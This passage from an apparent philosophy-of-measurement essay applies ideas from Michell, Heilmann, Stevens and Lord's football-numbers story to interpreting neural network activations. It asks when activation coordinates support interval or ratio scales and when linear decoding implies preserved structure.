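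Michell is more lenient about the evidence and doesn't require an operation that joins objects. He takes a + b = c to mean that the magnitude c consists entirely of the parts a and b. Physicists accept density and temperature as quantities on indirect evidence alone. A network may therefore have a ratio scale even if no one finds a component that adds two activations.

Some indirect evidence depends heavily on assumptions about error. In 2004, Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh defended psychological testing by arguing that item response models do test whether an attribute is quantitative. In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds that a person answers a question correctly equals the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Michell replied that claims to measure with such models "depend exclusively upon the weakest part of these models", the assumption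 that errors have a particular distribution.

If people never slipped, each would answer every question below their ability correctly and every harder question incorrectly, so we could infer only an order from the answers. All the information about distances comes from how often people slip, and from an assumption about how slips depend on distance. Llama's errors in comparing numbers likewise didn't show how the numbers were spaced. But a researcher can also directly measure how far the activations for each number scatter, which a psychologist can't do for abilities.

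Conrad Heilmann (2015) avoids the question of whether the quantity exists. *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement* treats the theory as a library of theorems about which qualitative relations numbers can represent. The objects can be hypothetical, provided it is clear which objects are in the set and how the relations apply to them. The theory then clarifies concepts before anyone measures anything. One of Heilmann's examples is the discount rate economists use to reduce the value of future benefits. They used such rates for decades before anyone worked out which judgements about the future would justify them.

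Researchers can reason backwards in the same way about the number helix, starting with the shape and working out which relations among numbers it would have to preserve for its line to be an interval scale. Heilmann's reading is enough for that step, and it makes the theory easy to apply to months or integers, which nobody measures. But a theorem about the concept of a month is not evidence about Llama. Rizza complains that Heilmann cuts the theory off from the scientific work that motivated it. This is a real danger with networks, since a researcher could describe a possible code in detail and never check whether a model has it. Heilmann's approach helps researchers state the hypothesis that they would then test in Michell's scientific task.

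### Numbers as conventions

Michell also argues, in *Representational Measurement Theory: Is Its Number Up?* (2021), that numbers exist in the world. On his view, systems we can measure already contain positive real numbers, as ratios between magnitudes, so people who measure estimate numbers rather than assign them. The opposing objection, from convention, is that different numbers, and different operations on them, can represent the same structure equally well. The structure therefore doesn't determine which ones to use, and a claim that activations contain particular numbers is partly a claim about the researcher's notation.

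Whether one rod counts as twice as long as another depends on how we combine rods. We usually lay them end to end, but we could also join them at a right angle and take the distance between their free ends as their combined length. Rods of lengths 3 and 4 then make 5. This operation satisfies the same axioms as the usual one, but its additive scale is the square of the length, since 9 + 16 = 25. On this scale, a rod of length 1.41 is about twice as long as a rod of length 1, because two rods of length 1 combine to make it.

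The founders of representational measurement theory admitted that parts of their representations were conventional. The philosophers Bennett and Miller argue that even the use of real numbers for mass or length is conventional in a sense, and they conclude that one can't infer the structure of a quantity from the structure of the numbers that represent it.

It is risky to infer that objects form a continuum because real numbers represent them. The representation may be only a homomorphism, which, unlike an isomorphism, doesn't have to use every number. Suppose a set contains rods of every positive rational length in metres and no others. A homomorphism maps these rods into the real numbers, but no rod has length √2, so the rods don't form a continuum.

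Computers store each coordinate of an activation with limited precision, so every coordinate is a fraction and has only finitely many possible values. We therefore can't tell from the coordinates whether a model encodes a "continuous" or "real-valued" time of year. Calling it either can only mean that a continuous quantity is a good idealisation of how the model behaves, for instance because intermediate activations have intermediate effects.

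Looking at the operations a network performs narrows the choice, as it did for the triviality objection, but many models can both add and multiply. For numbers above 1, multiplication satisfies the same axioms as joining rods, and its additive scale is the logarithm. This means 9 is twice 3 under multiplication, because 3 × 3 = 9, whereas 6 is twice 3 under addition. If a model had one component that added numbers and another that multiplied them, and both used the same activations, those activations would support two ratio scales. Anyone making a claim about ratios would then have to specify the operation.

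Deciding which steps are equal raises a similar problem, which the physicist Ernst Mach noticed in thermometers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, different liquids expand at different and nonlinearly related rates when heated, so two temperature intervals can be equal when measured with one liquid and unequal when measured with another. Mach held that there is no fact about which liquid is right until someone chooses a standard. The components that read an activation resemble these liquids. If one attention head responds equally to equal differences and another to equal ratios, the activation has no single spacing independent of the components that read it.

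Because the choice of numbers is a convention, a set of coordinates alone does not justify the claim that a network contains particular numbers, such as "this direction stores log n". This objection does not affect relational claims, such as that one rotation takes every month three months forward or that one head compares characters by difference, because they are equally true in any notation. These are also the claims that patching and steering can test.

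### Football numbers

A further objection concerns the statistics researchers use. In 1946 Stevens listed the statistics that each scale type permits. Nominal scales allow counts and the mode, ordinal scales add the median, and only interval and ratio scales allow means and standard deviations. If these restrictions are right, researchers shouldn't average quantities whose scale type they don't yet know, or fit straight lines to ordinal labels, and much of the evidence about activations depends on these practices. If the restrictions are wrong, scale types may not matter for analysing data at all.

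The psychometrician Frederic Lord thought structure preservation was the wrong standard. Lord (1952), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, called the view behind it a "libel" on test scores, and in 1953 he published a story mocking it. In the story, a professor sells football numbers from a machine, and the first-year students complain that theirs are too low. A statistician calculates the mean (54.3) and standard deviation (16.0) of all the numbers in the machine and compares the mean with the first-years' average. The professor protests that football numbers only identify players. The statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from", a line quoted in an early reply, *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*.

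The calculation makes sense, even though Stevens's rule forbids averaging nominal numbers. The average of a random sample of 1,600 numbers has a standard error of 16/√1,600 = 0.4, so an average below 53 would be more than three standard errors too low. That would be good evidence that someone had tampered with the machine.

*A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) explains why Lord's story doesn't refute Stevens. The numbers identify players, but they also represent how biased the machine is. The statistician's conclusion is about the bias, and for that property the numbers aren't nominal. The same numbers can have different scale types for different questions, so a researcher has to first ask which property the conclusion concerns.

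This clears up most worries about averaging activations. The coordinates of an activation are values the network computed, not labels someone assigned, so averaging them over prompts is a legitimate way to describe where the activations for April lie. But conclusions about what later layers receive can still be wrong, because Llama models, like many others, rescale each activation to a standard length before the next block processes it. Suppose two activations for April are (1, 0) and (0, 3). Their average is (0.5, 1.5), which points 72° away from the first. If we rescale both to length 1 and then average, the result points 45° away. When activations vary in length, the angle of their centroid therefore depends on whether we rescale before or after averaging, and researchers should check claims about it both ways.

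Fitting lines to ordinal labels is more dangerous. Suppose a researcher labels symptoms as mild, moderate or severe and codes them as 1, 2 and 3. The codes 1, 2 and 10 would preserve the order just as well. In layer A of a network, the activation centroids for the three labels lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 along a direction, and in layer B they lie at 0, 1 and 9. The table shows the R² of a straight line fitted to each layer.

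| | Codes 1, 2, 3 | Codes 1, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Layer B | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Layer A seems to represent severity more linearly with one coding, but layer B does with the other, so this comparison has no meaning for an ordinal variable. The researcher can still conclude that severity rises along the direction in both layers, because that holds under any coding that keeps the order. A test against shuffled labels can also show that activations and severity are related. In that test, the fitted line only serves to detect a relationship, as the average did in Lord's story.

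Stevens's rule therefore fails as a ban on calculations, but Suppes and Zinnes's definition of meaningfulness survives as a check on conclusions.

### How much one can decode

If homomorphism is too strict about errors and partly dependent on convention, one could drop it and ask only how much an activation reveals about the variable. Engineers have treated measuring instruments in this way, as channels that carry information about an object's state. If an instrument shows reading y, it conveys

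log [p(x | y) / p(x)]

about the state x, where p(x) is the probability of x before the reading and p(x | y) the probability after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a warning from the measurement scientist Luca Mari that the analogy is limited, because one can know a sender's message independently of its transmission but can't know an object's state with arbitrary precision without measuring it. That limit hardly matters for networks. The researcher wrote the prompt and knows which month it names, so this standard suits activations better than it suits thermometers.

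A code can preserve no obvious structure and still let a receiver recover what it encodes. In an example from Rizza, someone sends the positions of three islands as a string of 35 zeros and ones. The receiver factorises 35 into 5 × 7, draws a grid with five rows and seven columns, and marks the squares where the ones fall. This recovers the map exactly, although neighbouring islands can be seven places apart in the string. For some purposes, only recovery matters. A company checking whether a model's activations reveal a user's age doesn't need the ages to lie on a line.

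But decodability doesn't distinguish codes that a network would have to use in very different ways. Suppose one network places the digits 0 to 9 at ten evenly spaced points on a line, in numerical order. Another uses the same points but orders the digits alphabetically by their English names: 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0. If all digits are equally common and the noise is the same at every point, both codes carry the same amount of information, at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. A classifier trained to name the digit would be equally accurate on both.

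Only the numerical code preserves differences. Moving one point to the right in that code adds 1 to every digit except 9. In the alphabetical code, 4 is five points to the left of 3, but 5 is only one point to the left of 4, so a network would need a separate rule for each digit to add 1. If noise shifts a digit to a neighbouring point, the error is 1 in the numerical code but averages 3.3 in the alphabetical code, where a 9 can become a 1.

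A defender of decodability could require the decoder to be a straight line that outputs the number. The numerical code would then score an R² of 1 and the alphabetical code 0.37. But a straight line succeeds only if equal differences between digits correspond to equal distances between points, so this version of the decodability standard requires structure preservation.
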